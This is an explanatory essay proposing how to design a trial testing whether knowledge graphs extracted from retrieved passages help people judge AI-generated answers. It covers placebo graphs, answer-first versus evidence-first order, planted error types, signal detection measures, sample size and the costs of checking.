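If people accept more answers with the extracted graph than with passages alone, the cause could be the facts in the graph or the impression of rigour that a diagram gives. Comparing the real graph with an uninformative one can separate these explanations. The uninformative graph has as many nodes, arrows and working links, but its relations do not help anyone judge the answer. For the invented trial of drug A, it might show that the trial enrolled 212 people and that the second passage concerns older patients. These relations should be true, because false ones could mislead people and make the real graph look better. To check that the graph is uninformative, a pilot group would judge the answers using it alone. If they did better than people who saw only the answers, the graph would contain useful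 information.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) used a similar control with citations. Its 303 participants asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five links. Some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random links more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant links. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models stood in for readers and judged energy forecasts. Explanations made these judges more confident but no more accurate, and a placebo control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content.

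However, a scientific look does not always persuade people. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that trivial charts made people believe more strongly in a drug. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the test four times with a total of 623 people and found text with a chart no more persuasive than text alone. The uninformative graph might therefore have no effect. If so, any difference between the real graph and the passages would come from the graph's content.

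### Answer first or evidence first

Half of the people with each display would see the AI's answer immediately. The other half would see the question and the evidence and give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. VArify's second study introduced the graph and the delayed answer together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

The order matters because people who have seen an answer tend to look for evidence that agrees with it. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions with help from a language model that they had been told was usually but not always right. They were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always adopted the model's answer. Arguments for both options did not significantly improve accuracy overall, although in an exploratory analysis they helped when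 the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click to request it. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

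| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing prevented some over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the items that the AI got wrong. Neither result is visible in the overall scores. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a simple pause may work as well as a provisional answer. A test could control for this by giving the answer-first group a pause of similar length before they reply.

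Asking users more questions about an AI's output does not necessarily make them check it better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental load. Adding questions about what would happen if a step changed did not improve on this result, although participants found them more helpful than the questions about assumptions. A trial of graphs should therefore keep its questions to users simple and not treat users' preferences as evidence of better checking.

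### The answers that people would judge

The trial needs to include several kinds of answers, because a graph may make some errors easier to notice and others harder. Most of the examples use the two invented passages about drug A.

| Kind of item | Answer | What the graph shows | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Drug A reduced asthma attacks in adults not taking drug B | The benefit and the exception | Yes |
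| Unsupported claim | Drug A also shortened hospital stays | Nothing about hospital stays | No |
| Dropped condition | Drug A reduced asthma attacks in all the adults | The benefit without the exception | No |
| Missing evidence | Drug A will help Mr Hill, who is 80 and has asthma | The benefit, but not whether Mr Hill takes drug B | No |
| False relation in the graph | Drug B reduced asthma attacks | An arrow that confirms the answer | No |
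| Correct answer given without using the context | The country whose capital is Paris uses the euro | A path from Paris to France to the euro | Yes |

For each set of passages, researchers would write one supported answer and one unsupported answer and show them to different people with the same graph. They could then compare how often people reject each kind of answer when the material is the same. If false arrows appeared only with unsupported answers, researchers could not tell how often those arrows lead people to reject supported ones. Some of the supported answers should also depend on facts that the extractor missed, since the graph is most likely to make these look unsupported.

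Irons and colleagues edited their false answers to match the true ones in format and level of detail, so that participants could not recognize them by style. Researchers testing a graph would need to do the same. They should also finalize every item before the trial, because the errors planted in VArify's first study varied from one session to the next. Errors taken from real model outputs would be better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

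### Asking about support and use separately

Participants would judge separately whether the passages support an answer and whether the model used them to produce it. A single question, such as "Do you trust this answer?", would combine these judgments. If the model gave a supported answer from memory, as in the euro example, researchers could not mark a participant's reply to that question as right or wrong, because the passages support the answer but the model did not use them.

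Experts can label whether the passages support an answer by reading them, but labeling whether the model used a fact requires an experiment before the trial. Researchers would replace the decisive fact, much as Pham and colleagues did for thousands of questions in GRACE, and run the model several times with both the original and the altered passages. They would label the fact as used if the answer follows the replacement in nearly all runs, and as not used if the answer stays the same in nearly all runs. They would discard questions with mixed results.

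Ideally, the trial would pair each answer that a model gave without using the passages with the same answer from another model that did use them. Checkers would see identical screens for both, so the right reply would be "I can't tell", and the trial should offer that option.

The important measure is how many people claim to know whether the model used the passages. Suppose 20% of people who see only the passages say that the model used them, compared with 50% of people who also see the graph. The graph would then have given many people a false impression, even if it also helped them judge whether the passages support the answer. Questions about use should come in a separate block at the end because they might make people more suspicious in general.

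### Better judgment or more suspicion?

For the question about support, a hit is a wrong answer that a participant rejects, so the hit rate is the error detection rate. A false alarm is a supported answer that a participant rejects. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well people tell wrong answers from supported ones:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A second measure, the criterion, describes how readily people reject answers of any kind:

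c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A higher c means people are more willing to accept answers. In the invented results below, the last column assumes that 30% of answers are wrong.

| Invented result | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages alone | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 74% |
| Graph improves discrimination | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Graph makes people more suspicious | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 | 69% |
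| Graph makes people more accepting | 42% | 10% | 1.08 | 0.74 | 76% |

For passages alone, the calculation is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. Two of the graphs raise the error detection rate to 75%, but only one improves people's judgment. The other just makes people reject more answers, both right and wrong. The graph that makes people more accepting raises overall accuracy slightly, even though they catch fewer errors, because most answers are correct. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns more generally that two systems can produce the same accuracy while one changes how much evidence people demand.

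In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift in five language models that audited restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation came with an account of how another model had supposedly checked it. As these accounts became more elaborate, the auditors' false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7. The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors however elaborate the accounts were, so the study could not show whether such accounts would make subtler errors harder to catch. A trial of graphs should use errors that people with passages alone catch about 60% of the time, so that the rate can rise or fall when graphs are added.

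If a participant catches every error, z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and divides by the number of errors plus one. Six hits out of six then give a hit rate of 6.5/7, or 93%.

### Time, confidence and opened sources

Researchers would time every judgment, including wrong ones, and ask participants how likely they are to be right. People who are 90% confident on average but right only 70% of the time are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

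A display can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display for checking the work of AI agents that browse the web. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. In an earlier round with another 12 people, participants found errors least often with a flowchart of the agent's steps, one of three designs tested. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. A graph of the passages shows facts rather than steps, but it could reassure people in the same way.

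Software should also log which links people open. In Ding and colleagues' study, people inspected the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Participants should also report whether a source affected their decision, as they did in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), because a log cannot show this. In the graph conditions, the log would help explain missed errors by distinguishing people who never opened the link to an exception from people who opened it and still accepted the answer.

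### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that people catch 60% of the wrong answers with passages alone, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with the graph. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments per group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. This gives about 152 judgments of wrong answers per group, provided that they are independent.

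They are not independent if each person judges several answers, since a careful person tends to be careful throughout. If each person judges *m* wrong answers and the correlation between one person's judgments is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person judges 20 answers, six of them wrong, and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2. The trial then needs 304 judgments of wrong answers per display, which requires 51 people per display and 255 for all five. Comparing the extracted graph with each of the other four displays requires a stricter significance level of 1.25%, which raises the total to about 360 people.

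More specific questions require larger samples. If each person judged only one answer that omitted a condition, testing for that error separately would take 152 people for each of the five displays, or 760 in all, even at the 5% significance level. Testing whether the graph's benefit depends on seeing the evidence first would take about four times as many people as testing the benefit itself, assuming the two effects were the same size.

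A study also needs enough questions, because testing even a thousand participants on only ten could not show that the result applies to other questions. Recchia and colleagues drew on a pool of 192 questions and planned to use statistical models that account for differences among people and among questions, but some of the models failed to produce usable estimates. Running the planned analysis on simulated data before recruiting anyone would reveal such problems.

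### Experts, habits and rare errors

The trial should include both experts and laypeople and report their results separately. Experts are more likely to notice what is missing from a graph, as VArify's participants did with dosages, but they may also judge an answer from prior knowledge instead of using the display. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment on human oversight and concluded that people's knowledge of information the models lacked had probably contributed to its good results. Researchers could separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of the display by asking participants, before showing them the display, how likely they think each answer is to be true.

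An hour-long session is too short to show habituation. People may stop opening links after finding that 50 in a row confirm the graph. Researchers should therefore test the best designs from the first trial in a second one, in which people use them in their normal work for several weeks. The researchers should plant a few errors and correct them before anyone acts on them.

The second trial should also have a realistic error rate. Buçinca and colleagues made their AI wrong 25% of the time, and half of the answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* were wrong. High error rates make a trial cheaper but may make people unusually alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites a model in which supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. If only 5% of answers were wrong, each display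 would need 3,040 judgments to yield 152 judgments of wrong answers, before allowing for the correlation between one person's judgments.

### Counting the cost of checking

People may check less when checking takes more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. If graphs work similarly, their benefit should depend on how long and scattered the passages are, so the trial should vary both.

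*The Checking Problem* (2026) defines the burden of verification as the share of output that a person must still inspect. A graph reduces this burden only if people can safely skip the passages for some answers. The results for people given only the graph would show which kinds of answers, if any, can be checked safely without the passages.

Even a graph that improves judgment may not be worth the extra checking time. Suppose checking takes 45 seconds with passages alone and 75 seconds with the graph, a missed error adds ten minutes of later work, and a false alarm adds two. The next table applies these times to the invented results for passages alone and for the graph that improves discrimination.

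| Average cost per answer | Passages alone | Passages with graph |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of answers wrong | 2.23 minutes | 2.14 minutes |
| 5% of answers wrong | 1.33 minutes | 1.57 minutes |

At a 30% error rate, the graph saves about five seconds per answer. At 5%, it takes about 14 seconds more than it saves, although people still judge answers better with it. The calculation assumes that people catch the same share of errors at both rates, which is doubtful if rare errors are easier to miss. It also leaves out the resources needed to extract the graph. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that every reader of a scientific paper has to verify it again, so an aid made once can save time for many people. But a graph made for a single chatbot answer usually has only one reader.

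The same costs determine how suspicious people should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold for rejecting an answer. If correct decisions have no value beyond avoiding these costs, it simplifies to

β = [P(supported) / P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here β is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the answer is wrong than if it is supported before people should reject the answer. With 30% errors, β is (0.7/0.3) × (2/10) ≈ 0.47, so people should reject an answer even when the evidence leans somewhat in its favour. With 5% errors, β is 3.8, so they should reject it only on fairly strong evidence that it is wrong. A graph that makes people more suspicious could therefore be useful with an unreliable system but a nuisance with a reliable one, even if d′ stayed the same.
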